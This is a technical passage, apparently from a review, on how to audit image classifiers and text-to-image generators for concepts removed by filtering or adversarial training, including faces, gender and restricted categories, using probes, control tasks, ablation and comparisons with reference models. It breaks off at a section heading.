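
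### Face-like objects as a test for whole models

Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, applied the same idea to the answers that models give. They cut out the face-like regions from photographs of objects in which people see faces, and made three controls for each region: a piece of background from the same photograph, the region cut into 64 tiles and shuffled, and a plain patch of the region's average colour. Six models then classified each image as human, animal, cartoon, alien or other. None of these models had faces removed from its training, so the study provides a method for audits rather than evidence about removal.

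The researchers call the difference between two rates pareidolic selectivity, after pareidolia, the experience of seeing faces in objects:

Δ = (share of face-like regions called human) − (share of controls called human)

A positive value means the answer depends at least partly on the face-like arrangement. The table shows results for four models on 400 regions that people had not read as human, when the question described each option as a kind of face. The last column uses the shuffled control.

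| Model | Face-like region | Background | Shuffled | Plain colour | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0% | 12.2% | 25.0% | 0% | +34.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2% | 51.5% | 59.0% | 100% | −7.8 |
| SmolVLM | 4.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% | +4.6 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 18.8% | 28.2% | 86.0% | 31.0% | −67.2 |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, two models that answer questions about images, called roughly half the face-like regions human. We can tell only from the controls that LLaVA-1.5 was responding to the face-like arrangement, while Qwen2-VL also called plain patches of colour human. Qwen2-VL also answered "human" to this question when it received no image.

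The wording of the question also affected the results. When the options were only the five category names, LLaVA-1.5 called 11.0% of the face-like regions and 16.8% of the backgrounds human. An auditor who asks a model whether it recognises a removed concept should therefore word the question in several ways and include images with nothing in them.

For a single channel, the auditor can compare activations on the same four versions of each picture, which avoids the problem of wording. Wording still matters if the auditor labels channels with CLIP, as CLIP-Dissect does. CLIP ViT-B/32 classified 86% of the shuffled regions as human, partly because none of the other options described them well. The figure fell to 22% when Chen and colleagues used four descriptions per category and described "other" with phrases such as "a texture or pattern that is not a face". CLIP-Dissect's list of 20,000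 words includes many more alternatives, but they don't help an auditor who ranks channels only by their score for "face". That auditor should test the highest-ranked channels on shuffled faces before counting them.

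## Reading the concept from many units and testing whether the network uses it

Tests of single units can miss a concept that a network represents in the combined activity of many units. To find such a concept, an auditor can train a small classifier, called a probe, on a whole layer's activations. If the probe succeeds, the auditor can then run an ablation to test whether the network uses the concept.

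### How a probe works

The auditor freezes the network's weights, runs labelled images through the network, and records the activations of one layer. Half of the images contain faces. The auditor then trains the probe on most of these records and tests it on the rest, which should come from images of different people.

The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and turns the sum into a probability:

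p(face) = σ(w · a + b)

Here, a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is an offset, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only w and b. The table uses invented activations to show how such a probe can find faces when no single channel is selective for them.

| Image | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Wheel | 8 | 2 | 10 |
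| Printed text | 2 | 8 | 10 |

Channel 1 responds most strongly to wheels and channel 2 to text, so a search for face channels would find neither. But if the probe gives both channels a weight of 1 and uses an offset of −11, its total is positive only for the face. A probe on a real layer can combine hundreds of weakly selective channels in this way.

Half the images should show a face, because accuracy is otherwise hard to interpret. In the ImageNet photographs, 17% show a face, so a probe that always predicted "no face" would be right 83% of the time.

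### Face tasks on networks trained without faces

Xu and colleagues tested how well their network, trained without faces, could support two face tasks. In both this network and an ordinary AlexNet, they replaced the fully connected layers with a new classifier that took the last convolutional layer as input. In the first task, the classifier sorted images into 205 categories, one of which was faces. In the second, it identified photographs of 133 people, where chance accuracy was 0.75%. They then repeated both tasks with ResNet-18, a deeper network.

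| Network | Faces recognised as faces | People identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, trained without faces | 86.5% | 69.3% |
| AlexNet, ordinary | 93.9% | 65.9% |
| ResNet-18, trained without faces | 92.9% | 65.3% |
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 96.0% | 59.8% |

The first column appears to give the share of new face photographs that the classifier put in the face category. Xu and colleagues don't report a false alarm rate, and a classifier that called every image a face would score 100% on this measure. Theirs clearly didn't, because it sorted 67.4% of images from all 205 categories correctly, compared with 0.49% for guessing. Still, the 86.5% isn't comparable with a balanced accuracy from another study.

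The deprived AlexNet was significantly better than the ordinary one at telling people apart (p = 0.002). Xu and colleagues suggest an explanation for both columns. The deprived network's activations for different faces were less similar to each other, which would make individuals easier to tell apart. Its activations for faces also overlapped more with those for other objects, which would make faces harder to separate as a category. But the significance test compared only one network of each kind, using their accuracy on each of 133 people, so it doesn't account for differences between training runs. ResNet-18 showed a gap in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

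The classifiers were trained on faces, although the networks were not. For the second task, Xu and colleagues trained the classifier on 250 labelled photographs of each person, or 33,250 in total. The classifier learned from these photographs how to tell people apart, and the network only had to produce activations that preserved the differences between them. The results therefore show that features learned from other objects are useful for recognising faces, but not that the deprived network could recognise anyone by itself.

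The classifiers were also much larger than a typical probe. Their first layer connected 43,264 activations to 4,096 intermediate values, which takes about 177 million weights. The first task had 14,350 training images, so there were more than 12,000 weights per image. A classifier of this size can learn complicated rules of its own. Xu and colleagues report no results for an untrained network with the same classifier, so we can't tell how much the network's training on objects contributed.

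The faces and objects also came from different collections, so a classifier might partly learn to recognise how each collection frames its subjects. The same problem affects *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, in which five frozen networks with a newly trained final layer distinguished faces from objects with over 97% accuracy. The researchers matched image sizes and rescaled pixel values, but this doesn't remove differences in composition.

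They also tested the networks on pictures from other collections, which gives better evidence. The networks classified 13–20% of photographs of face-like objects as faces, compared with 5–7% of ordinary objects, which suggests that they were responding at least partly to face-like patterns. The networks had probably seen clear human faces, although the paper describes them as having seen none because ImageNet's maintainers blurred the faces in 2021. They used PyTorch's standard weights, and weights of this kind were in use before the blurring. Xu and colleagues and Hernandez and colleagues both treat such networks as ordinary ones.

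### Why fine-tuning can't show where face knowledge came from

Yang and colleagues tested face attributes, such as smiling and wearing glasses, on CelebA. They used only 5,000 training images because the full dataset is so large that pretraining makes little difference. They replaced the networks' output layer and trained all the weights for another 90 passes through the data, rather than freezing the networks. The table shows the mean average precision, which is higher when a network ranks images with an attribute above images without it.

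| Network | No pretraining | Ordinary ImageNet | Blurred faces | Covered faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 41.8 | 55.5 | 50.7 | 52.5 |
| ShuffleNet | 36.5 | 55.6 | 52.5 | 53.5 |
| VGG13 | 47.2 | 58.4 | 59.0 | 58.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 48.7 | 42.8 | 50.9 | 50.4 |
| Average of all eight networks | 45.2 | 53.1 | 53.6 | 53.8 |

The effect of removing faces from pretraining varied widely between networks, although the averages suggest that it did no harm. AlexNet scored 4.8 points lower after pretraining on blurred faces. ResNet-50 did worse with ordinary pretraining than with none, which suggests that something went wrong in its training. Without ResNet-50, the average score is 54.6 with ordinary pretraining and 54.0 with blurred faces.

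These results can't show whether the networks had learned anything about faces before fine-tuning on CelebA. Yang and colleagues suggest that pretraining may have taught only low-level features, and that the networks learned about faces during fine-tuning. Two of their results fit this explanation. Networks with no pretraining still averaged 45.2, so fine-tuning alone can teach a network a good deal about faces. Covering faces with grey boxes during pretraining also hurt performance no more than blurring them, so the traces of a face left by blurring were probably not essential.

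Repeating the test with frozen networks would separate what they learned before CelebA from what they learned during training on it. If a linear probe on the frozen layers did as well for networks pretrained on blurred images as for those pretrained on ordinary ones, the useful features must have been there before CelebA.

### The image already contains the face

If a layer preserves a photograph of a face, a powerful enough probe will find the face in it, whatever the network has learned. This objection applies to every probe, and the data-processing inequality from information theory makes it precise.

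Let C be the label "face" or "no face", X the image, and R the representation, which the network computes from X alone. The mutual information I(C; R) measures how much knowing R reduces uncertainty about C. The inequality states that

I(C; R) ≤ I(C; X)

*On the Upper Limit of Separability* (2017) gives a short proof. The information that X and R together provide about C can be split in two ways:

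I(C; X) + I(C; R | X) = I(C; R) + I(C; X | R)

The representation adds no information about the label once we know the image, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right can't be negative, so I(C; R) can't exceed I(C; X). The two are equal if the representation keeps all the information the image contains about the label.

An untrained network that gives every image a different pattern of activations loses no information about the images. In this sense, it contains as much information about faces as a network trained on a million faces. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) makes the same argument about language models, whose representations contain no more information about grammar than the original sentence does.

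They concluded that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however large. A probe q gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

I(C; R) ≥ H(C) − H_q(C | R)

H(C) is the uncertainty about the label without the representation, which is 1 bit if half the images show faces. H_q(C | R) is the probe's average loss, where the loss on each image is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct label. If the average loss is 0.3 bits, the representation contains at least 0.7 bits about faces. A better probe with an average loss of 0.1 bits would raise the bound to 0.9 bits. But the true value may be 1 bit for every network in the audit, including the untrained one, so measuring it more accurately wouldn't help the auditor tell them apart.

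The best reply is that information can be present without being easy to use. Suppose an image has two pixels, each either +1 or −1, and the concept is present when they match. No weighted sum of the two pixels can separate matching pairs from the others. If a layer multiplies the pixels, its output is +1 for a match and −1 otherwise, and a probe with a single weight can read the concept perfectly. The layer adds no information and even loses some, but it makes the concept much easier to read.

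Researchers have formalised this idea in at least two ways. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) uses V-information, a measure that counts only the information a chosen family of probes, V, can extract. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) proves that the data-processing inequality doesn't hold for an observer who has to learn from a limited number of examples, so processing an image can give that observer more usable information. For an audit, this means comparing how easily a probe finds the concept in different networks.

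### Controls for a probe

The most important control is to train the same probe on an untrained network with the same architecture. Its accuracy there can't come from the network's training. Even simple filters may give a fairly good result. *Object recognition in primates* (2024) tested a model built from filters like those in the primary visual cortex. A linear classifier distinguished faces from other objects better with this model than with a model of the preceding stage of vision, though much less well than with a modern network.

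A suitable baseline can make an impressive result look modest. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT, a language model that represents each word in its context, with a control that ignored context. BERT gave higher estimates of information about part of speech in only five of eleven languages. Its advantage was at most 12% for grammatical relations between words.

Control tasks test whether the probe could have learned almost anything. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. They then measured a probe's selectivity, its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. An auditor of a vision model could randomly label categories instead of words, for example "yes" for chairs and horns and "no" for flowers and hands. The accuracies in the table are invented.

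| Probe | Finds faces | Learns the random grouping | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Large | 92% | 85% | 7 points |

The large probe is slightly better at finding faces, but it learns an arbitrary rule almost as well, so its success is weaker evidence about the representation. Hewitt and Liang found a similar pattern in part-of-speech tagging, where linear probes were more selective than larger ones at similar accuracy.

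Accuracy on the random task depends on the representation as well as the probe, so it is too simple to take high selectivity as evidence that the representation encodes the property, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, does. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the random task fell substantially when the researchers replaced a trained language model with a random one. An image network that separates chairs from flowers well will also make it easier to learn a random grouping of them. Auditors should therefore run the control task on every comparison network and report both accuracies as well as the difference.

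A probe's accuracy needs to be compared with results from several sets of random labels, because some random groupings are easier to learn than others. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) divides the gap between the real result and the average random result by the standard deviation of the random results. If a face probe scores 90% and the random tasks average 60%, the gap is six standard deviations when the standard deviation is 5 points, but two when it is 15.

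Random labels can also test whether a probe relies on a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether a language model would succeed from different points in its reasoning. A probe could have scored well by recognising the position of each point alone. The researchers shuffled the labels among points at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but broke any other link between the hidden states and success. Probes trained on the real labels still did better than those trained on the shuffled labels.

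For face probes, the collection an image comes from is a similar shortcut. The auditor can shuffle the face labels within each collection, so that a probe can succeed only by learning which collections contain more faces. This requires collections that include images both with and without faces. In the study by Xu and colleagues, all the faces come from one collection and all the objects from another, so shuffling within a collection would leave every label unchanged.

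Finally, the auditor can vary the number of labelled images. The next table shows invented accuracies for the same linear probe on three networks.

| Labelled images | Untrained | Trained without faces | Trained with faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 55% | 75% | 90% |
| 200 | 66% | 88% | 95% |
| 20,000 | 89% | 95% | 97% |

The probe works well on all three networks when trained on 20,000 labelled images, but with only 20 it does little better than guessing on the untrained network. Its accuracy across a range of training-set sizes is therefore much more informative than its accuracy at the largest size alone.

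The description length method reduces the curve to one number. The probe predicts each label before seeing it, then learns from it, and the auditor adds up the probe's log loss in bits. With 1,000 labels, half of them "face", guessing would give a total of 1,000 bits. If the loss is 1 bit for each of the first 10 labels, 0.3 for each of the next 90 and 0.1 for each of the last 900, the total is 10 + 27 + 90 = 127 bits. If the total for another network is 500 bits, the probe may end up predicting equally well, but it has to learn much more from the labels to do so.

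### Training a network against a probe

The controls matter especially when the developer has removed a concept with a training penalty. In the method of Wang and colleagues, a critic network tries to predict gender from an intermediate layer, while the main network trains to minimise

L_task − λ · L_critic

L_task measures the main network's errors at recognising objects or actions, and L_critic measures the critic's errors. The weight λ sets how strongly training pushes the main network to increase the critic's errors.

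Wang and colleagues measured the leakage of gender by training a separate classifier, which they call an attacker, on the finished model's outputs. Because men and women appeared equally often in its test, guessing would give 50%. But some leakage is unavoidable if certain objects appear more often with men or women, because even a perfect list of the objects would reveal something about gender. They therefore calculated

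amplification = model leakage − dataset leakage at the same accuracy

The second term comes from randomly changing correct labels until they are as inaccurate as the model's, then training an attacker to predict gender from them. On COCO, a dataset of labelled everyday scenes, attackers predicted gender correctly 67.7% of the time from the original labels, 60.5% from the changed labels and 70.5% from the model's outputs. The amplification, measured against the changed labels, was 9.9 points.

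The next table compares ways of reducing leakage on COCO. The F1 score measures how well the model recognises objects.

| Method | Model leakage | Amplification | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 9.9 | 53.8 |
| Faces blacked out | 69.5% | 9.3 | 51.8 |
| Whole people blacked out | 65.7% | 6.0 | 48.7 |
| Critic at the last convolutional layer | 64.9% | 4.6 | 52.5 |

Blacking out faces reduced the leakage by only one point, so most of the information about gender must have been elsewhere in the picture. The critic worked much better, with little loss of accuracy. On imSitu, a dataset of people performing actions, it reduced leakage from 76.9% to 62.7% and amplification from 20.5 to 6.6 points.

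Wang and colleagues summarise these results as a reduction of 53–67%, but those figures refer to amplification. Leakage above the 50% expected from guessing fell by 27% on COCO and 53% on imSitu. Gender was still readable from the outputs of both models.

Gender may have been even easier to read from the layer that the critic attacked than from the outputs. The outputs depend on that layer, so by the data-processing inequality the layer contains at least as much information about gender as they do. Wang and colleagues measured leakage only at the outputs, and they describe their estimates as lower bounds. For the original COCO model, attackers with two or four layers scored between 70.5% and 71.0%, while a one-layer attacker scored 68.8%. Training the four-layer attacker on a quarter of the data lowered its score from 70.5% to 68.5%.

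A new probe can succeed where the critic failed because the main network trains only against that critic. Suppose one activation is +1 for women and −1 for men, and the critic has learned this rule. If training reverses the signs, the critic will be wrong about every image, which the penalty rewards. But gender is still as readable as before, and a new probe will quickly learn the reversed rule. The critic can learn it too, but training may then change the encoding again. An auditor's probe doesn't have this problem because the activations no longer change.

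The information may also take a form that the critic can't detect. A linear critic would miss gender if the network encoded it in whether two activations match, as in the two-pixel example. If λ is small, the network may keep information about gender because it helps the network recognise objects. The auditor should therefore train several new probes, of different sizes, on the attacked layer and on the layers after it.

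### Ablation tests whether the network uses the concept

A probe can read information that the network never uses, so the auditor also needs an ablation. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures that often showed the correct class name in a corner. Its accuracy was 58.8% on test pictures with misleading names and 69.9% on pictures without them. Switching off 13 of its text units raised accuracy on the pictures with misleading names by 4.9 points, which closed 44% of the gap.

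To choose the 13 units, the researchers first switched off each of the 300 text units one at a time and measured how much accuracy fell on pictures like those in training. They then switched the units off cumulatively, starting with those that had reduced accuracy least when switched off. Ranking all the network's units the same way, without MILAN's descriptions, gave a much smaller gain.

This is good evidence that the network was using some of its text units and that those units caused some of its errors. But the test set had only 1,000 pictures, so the gain is 49 more correct answers from one trained network, or 31 when the researchers chose the number of units without looking at those pictures. The researchers could also have counted how often the network answered with the name written in the corner, before and after the ablation. A fall in that number would show more directly that the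 network had stopped using the text.

The experiment doesn't show that the network used all 300 text units. A unit can respond strongly to a concept and still have little effect, because later layers may give it almost no weight or other units may duplicate it. Suppose two channels each have an activation of 10 for faces, and a later unit responds whenever their sum exceeds 5. The later unit still responds if either channel is switched off, but stops if both are. The auditor should therefore ablate groups of units as well as single ones.

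The effect also depends on the images and outputs in the test. Switching off the 13 text units one at a time had little effect on accuracy on ordinary pictures, but together the units caused many errors on the misleading ones. An ImageNet classifier has no output for "face", so switching off its face channels could affect only its scores for other things, such as masks and harmonicas.

### How ablation can mislead

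Ablation can also make units look more important than they are. Suppose a channel's activation is close to 10 for every image. It carries almost no information about what an image shows, but later layers were trained with values near 10. Setting it to zero gives those layers an input they have never received, and accuracy may fall for that reason alone. Replacing the activation with its average across images removes the differences between images with less disturbance to later layers.

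The position of the units in the network matters too. Hernandez and colleagues also grouped the units of an ImageNet classifier by their descriptions and gradually removed each group. Compared with removing random units, accuracy fell faster when they removed units whose descriptions contained many adjectives, and more slowly when they removed units whose descriptions combined very different things, like dog faces and cupcakes. But the units with many adjectives were most common in early layers, and the mixed units in late ones. Damage to an early layer affects every layer after it, so position could explain part of the difference. Choosing the random units from the same layers would have been a better control.

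Removing groups of different sizes causes a similar problem. *Object recognition in primates* found that the filters for the coarsest detail played no major role in distinguishing faces from objects. The paper notes that the model had fewer of these filters, so removing them was a smaller change.

In that experiment, the filters fed a classifier that the researchers had added, so removing them showed what the classifier relied on, not what the network used. Similarly, if an auditor switches off some units and a face probe becomes less accurate, this shows only that the probe needed those units. To find out whether the network needs them, the auditor has to measure how switching them off changes the network's original outputs.

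If switching off a face unit lowers accuracy on dogs, the network may have been using the unit's response to dog faces or to fur. To find out whether the unit's response to human faces matters, the auditor has to compare images with and without human faces.

### The missing test for face units

A brief literature search found no study that ablated face units in a network trained with faces removed. Neither Hernandez and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues switched off the face channels they found.

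Yang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They took networks trained on images with blurred faces and tested them on the original photographs. Top-5 accuracy was on average 0.67 points lower than for networks trained and tested on the originals, but only 0.4 points lower when the test images were blurred too. Clear faces therefore seem to have slightly lowered these networks' accuracy overall, although they could still have helped with particular categories.

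A direct test would use categories where faces are most likely to matter, such as snorkels. Faces cover 31% of the average snorkel's bounding box, and blurring them lowered accuracy on snorkels by 6 points. The auditor would set each face channel to its average value, then do the same to an equal number of other channels from the same layers. The table gives invented results for photographs of snorkels.

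| Photographs | Nothing ablated | Face channels ablated | Other channels ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear face visible | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| No face visible | 78% | 74% | 75% |

Ablating the face channels lowers accuracy by 12 points when a face is visible and by 4 when it isn't. Ablating the other channels lowers it by 3 points in both cases. The effect specific to faces is (12 − 3) − (4 − 3) = 8 points, which would be good evidence that the network uses its face channels to recognise snorkels.

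An effect near zero would be harder to interpret, because other units might carry the same information. The auditor could then remove the direction that a linear probe uses to find faces. If w is the probe's list of weights, the new activations are

a_new = a − ((w · a) / (w · w)) · w

After this change, w · a_new is zero for every image, so the probe gives the same answer for all of them. A newly trained probe may still detect faces along another direction, so the auditor repeats the step until new linear probes do no better than guessing. As a control, the auditor removes the same number of random directions. If accuracy on snorkels with visible faces still doesn't fall, the network probably doesn't rely on any face information that a linear probe can read from that layer.

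## Auditing image generators trained on filtered data

An ImageNet classifier has no output for faces, so auditors had to look for signs of them inside the network. With a text-to-image generator, an auditor can also type in the name of the removed concept and check whether the generated image shows it.

### How a text-to-image generator works

Most of this research uses the generator Stable Diffusion, which has three parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers. A denoising network starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of about 50 steps, guided by the encoded prompt. A decoder then turns the result into pixels.

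To train the denoising network, the developer adds random noise ε to a training image and gives the network the noisy image x_t, the encoded caption c and the step t. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error

‖ε_θ(x_t, c, t) − ε‖²

where ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise. The network can only separate noise from content if it learns what images with a given caption tend to look like, and that is why it can later draw one from noise alone.

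An auditor can examine an image generator's internal activations by adding noise to a photograph of the removed concept and running the denoising network on it. The auditor can then search, probe or ablate those activations as in a classifier. The activations change from one denoising step to the next, so the auditor should record them at several steps.

A recognisable picture of the concept proves that the generator can depict it, but a failed prompt is only weak evidence that it can't. If a generator draws a zebra in 1% of the pictures it makes when prompted for one, 20 pictures have an 18% chance of including a zebra, and by the rule of three the auditor needs about 300 for a 95% chance. Describing a zebra might also work better than using the word "zebra".

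### Concept filtering with an imperfect detector

In the notation introduced earlier, D is the set of image-caption pairs and D_C′ contains the pairs whose images show a concept from the unwanted set C′. Perfect filtering would leave D without D_C′. A real developer has only a detector, L̂_c, which may use the caption as well as the image, so the training set also keeps

{(x, t) ∈ D_C′ : L̂_c(x, t) is false for every c in C′}

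A filtered dataset still contains the images that the detector missed. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* tested more than 20 automated ways of detecting children, and the best found 94% of the images that showed a child. At that rate, filtering a collection with 10 million images of a concept would leave 600,000 of them.

The paper defines a filtering defence by four choices: which concepts to filter, how to define them, which detector to use, and which parts of the generator to train from scratch. Choosing which concepts to filter is harder when the unwanted content is a combination of them. For example, if a developer removed only the images of horses wearing hats, the generator would still learn about horses and hats, and might put them together. To prevent such pictures, the developer has to filter out all the horses or all the hats.

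Filtering more broadly protects more but makes the generator less useful. One earlier team removed every image of a person and then could not get its model to draw people. Even removing only images of children made it harder to generate related scenes, such as playgrounds.

In tests with a harmless stand-in for the prohibited content, filtering gave limited protection when users could only send prompts, and none when they had the model's weights.

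### Building a removed whole from permitted parts

A generator's ability to draw a combination missing from its training data, such as a horse wearing a hat, depends partly on which other combinations it was trained on. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, using simple computer-drawn shapes so they could control exactly what each generator was trained on. Generators trained on many colour-and-shape combinations, with few images of each, drew new combinations better than generators trained on few combinations with many images of each.

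Removing only one combination from the training data may not stop a model from learning to draw it. The study's four shapes and eight colours make 32 combinations. If a developer deletes every red triangle, the other 31 remain, including triangles in seven other colours and the three other shapes in red, and these examples provide close to ideal conditions for learning to draw a red triangle.

Asking a generator for a part that was removed altogether is more like asking it to go beyond the range of its training, and the generators did worse at that. After training on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels, they reliably drew circles with a radius of up to 24 pixels but failed at 27 and above. After training on pictures of two to seven circles, they drew the right number only 52.5% of the time when prompted for zero, one, eight or nine. The comparison with filtering is loose because size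 and number lie on a scale, unlike most removed concepts.

The results also varied between training runs that differed only in their random seed. Sethi and colleagues trained ten generators to draw arrows at angles between 45° and 315°. On the angles left out, four of the ten had an average error below 2°, while three had errors above 30° near 0°, the angle furthest from the training angles. So if an auditor finds that one generator can't produce a removed concept, another trained on identical data may still be able to.

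Failures to combine concepts have been hard to predict. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) notes that image generators often combine familiar concepts into objects that don't exist, but fail on other combinations that seem no more complicated. In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley (2025) tested whether generators of simple 3D scenes could draw more objects than any training image contained, and only some could. In the successful ones, the change the network made at each point of the image depended mainly on nearby pixels and the relevant part of the instructions. When she forced a failing model to work in this local way, it succeeded too.

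Local calculations inside a generator may be a warning sign for auditors. If a generator has them, its failure to produce a removed combination when prompted is less reassuring. The evidence so far comes from simple scenes, and nobody has shown that the test works on photographs.

### How a text encoder can bring in the concept

Developers usually train the denoising network from scratch but keep a pretrained text encoder and image decoder, because training all three is expensive. The text encoder may have learned the removed concept from its own training data. CLIP, the text encoder in Stable Diffusion, was trained on captioned images that no one had filtered for this purpose.

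The table shows how this could matter for a generator trained without zebras, using an invented encoder that describes each phrase with two numbers.

| Text | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| horse | 1 | 0 |
| striped shirt | 0 | 1 |
| zebra | 1 | 1 |

The denoising network learns from the permitted images to draw a horse's body when the first number is high and stripes when the second is high. A prompt for a zebra then produces a striped horse, even though the denoising network never trained on a zebra, because the encoder gives the prompt high values for both numbers.

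Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) took unusual care to avoid this in *Opt-In Art*. They wanted a generator that had learned only from photographs, so they trained the denoising network and the decoder from scratch on filtered images. They used BERT, which was trained only on text, as the text encoder. BERT has no visual knowledge of paintings, but it may still have learned from written descriptions that zebras resemble striped horses. A text-only encoder therefore reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

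The filter removed most of the artwork but not all of it. A manual check of 10,000 images found artwork in 315 before filtering, and a similar check found it in 72 afterwards. At that rate, about 66,000 of the 9.11 million images in the full set would contain artwork. Much of the artwork found in the second check was sculptures or logos, and none was paintings. By the rule of three, however, up to about 2,700 paintings could remain in the full set.

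To measure the encoder's contribution, an auditor could train the same denoising network twice on the same filtered images, once with CLIP and once with an encoder trained only on text. If the version with CLIP generates the removed concept more often, CLIP is the likely reason.

### Pristine Models

In *Pristine Models*, Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) propose training an image generator on images of unwanted concepts but keeping what it learns from them in a part that the developer can delete. They compare this with a full model, trained on all the images, and a safe model, trained only on images without those concepts. These two reference models are the kind of matched pair that an audit of a filtered generator needs.

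The method changes the attention layers, where the network relates words to positions in the image. Each of these layers has three branches with separate weights, called shared, safe and unsafe. A language model splits every caption in two. If teapots are unwanted, "a bronze teapot on a wooden table" becomes "a teapot", which goes to the unsafe branch, and "an object made of bronze on a wooden table", which goes to the shared branch. The network then adds both branches' changes to its activations x:

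x ← x + Δx_shared + Δx_unsafe

Permitted images use the safe branch instead of the unsafe one. After training, the developer deletes the unsafe branch, hoping to remove knowledge of teapots but keep knowledge of bronze and tables. This is not guaranteed, because the layers outside attention also train on the unwanted images.

To illustrate the idea, the researchers treated the handwritten digits 0–4 as safe and 5–9 as unsafe, and only the unsafe digits appeared in thick strokes. After they removed the unsafe branch, the model could draw thick versions of 0–4, which it had never trained on, but could not draw 5–9.

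#### Results on ImageNet

In the main ImageNet experiment, 131 classes were treated as safe, nearly all of them dogs and their relatives. The other 869, including teapots, daisies and garbage trucks, stood in for unsafe content. The researchers generated ten images per class against a plain background and used a strong classifier to check whether each image showed the requested class. They tested two designs, the U-Net from Stable Diffusion and a newer transformer called MMJiT.

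| Model | Safe classes, U-Net | Unsafe classes, U-Net | Safe classes, MMJiT | Unsafe classes, MMJiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 82% | 67% | 83% | 56% |
| Safe | 80% | 2% | 79% | 0% |
| Pristine, unsafe branch removed | 81% | 0% | 91% | 0% |
| Pristine, unsafe branch in use | 4% | 42% | 0% | 62% |

The last row is good evidence that the unsafe branch contains much of what the model needs to draw the unsafe classes, but further tests suggest that the branch may not contain all of it.

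When the prompts described an unsafe class without naming it, such as a small red beetle with black spots for a ladybug, the Pristine model drew the right class 2.82% of the time with the U-Net and 6.20% with MMJiT. The rates for the full models were 32.30% and 40.21%. An auditor who tested the Pristine MMJiT model only with class names would have reported a rate of zero. The classifier may have mislabeled some of these images, and the safe U-Net scored 2.80% on the same test, so the U-Net result is no evidence that the Pristine model learned more about the unsafe classes than the safe one did.

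Another measure, recall, is the share of real images that resemble something in the generator's output. For unsafe images, recall was 0.22 for the Pristine version of MMJiT and 0.05 for the safe model. The generated images may have picked up only backgrounds and materials from the unsafe data, as the researchers intended, but an auditor would want to look at the images before accepting that explanation.

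The difference between the safe models' results, 2% and 0%, may come partly from their text encoders. The U-Net used CLIP, while MMJiT used Flan-T5, a language model trained on text. This fits the idea that CLIP brings in some visual knowledge, but the two networks also differ in design. Another possible source is content left in the training data. ImageNet labels only the main subject of an image, so photographs in the dog classes could still show tennis balls and sofas.

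Training on the unwanted images improved the pictures. Among the U-Net versions, the full model scored 0.68 on how well an image matches its full caption, the Pristine model 0.63 and the safe model 0.48. Giving the safe version of MMJiT about as many weights as the Pristine version didn't close the gap between them, so the extra training images are a more likely cause than the extra weights.

The researchers also tested composition directly by prompting for dogs made of each of ten materials, such as bronze and algae, that were common in the unsafe classes but rare among the dogs. They scored each image by its similarity to a picture from a stronger generator. The full model averaged 0.7705 and the safe model 0.6890. The Pristine model averaged 0.7404, 63% of the way from the safe model to the full one.

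A model that can draw a bronze dog after learning bronze from statues may also be able to reassemble an unwanted object from parts in the shared branch. Sundara Rajan and colleagues define knowledge of a concept as the ability to reproduce the whole. To suppress Batman, for example, they aim to prevent the recognisable combination of mask, cape and suit, while leaving the model able to draw each one. An audit of such a model should therefore use descriptions of the parts as well as the character's name.

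#### Results on CC12M

The second experiment used CC12M, a set of about 12 million captioned web images. The researchers restricted 11 categories, including dogs, dinosaurs, landmarks, weapons and fictional characters. An automatic tagger found at least one of these categories in about 38% of the images. They then gave each model 500 prompts per category and used another model to check whether the generated images showed the restricted category. DPG-Bench and PRISM-Bench measure how well a model follows harmless prompts.

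| Model | Restricted category shown | DPG-Bench | PRISM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 56.42% | 84.21 | 5.59 |
| Safe | 5.87% | 79.30 | 4.79 |
| Pristine | 13.29% | 82.31 | 5.02 |

The Pristine model showed a restricted category in about 730 of the 5,500 images, more than twice as many as the safe model, which did so in about 320. It regained 61% of the quality that the safe model had lost on DPG-Bench, but only 29% on PRISM-Bench. It is a compromise between the two reference models, and the safe model is better for a developer who considers any restricted image a serious failure.

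The safe model's 5.87% is just as interesting for an audit, because filtering was supposed to have removed these categories from its training data. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the possible causes, which include images the tagger missed, composition, the text encoder and mistakes by the judge.

Two features of the judging could also make the rates too low. The tagger and the judge both came from the Qwen family, so they may overlook the same things. If the tagger failed to recognise an unusual kind of dinosaur, that kind would stay in the safe training set, and the judge might then fail to recognise it in the output. The judge also had instructions to reject depictions that looked malformed or poorly generated. An auditor looking for traces of a concept should count badly drawn dinosaurs too, although rejecting them is reasonable when measuring quality. Human reviewers should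 check a sample of the images that the judge rejected.

### SAE-Audit

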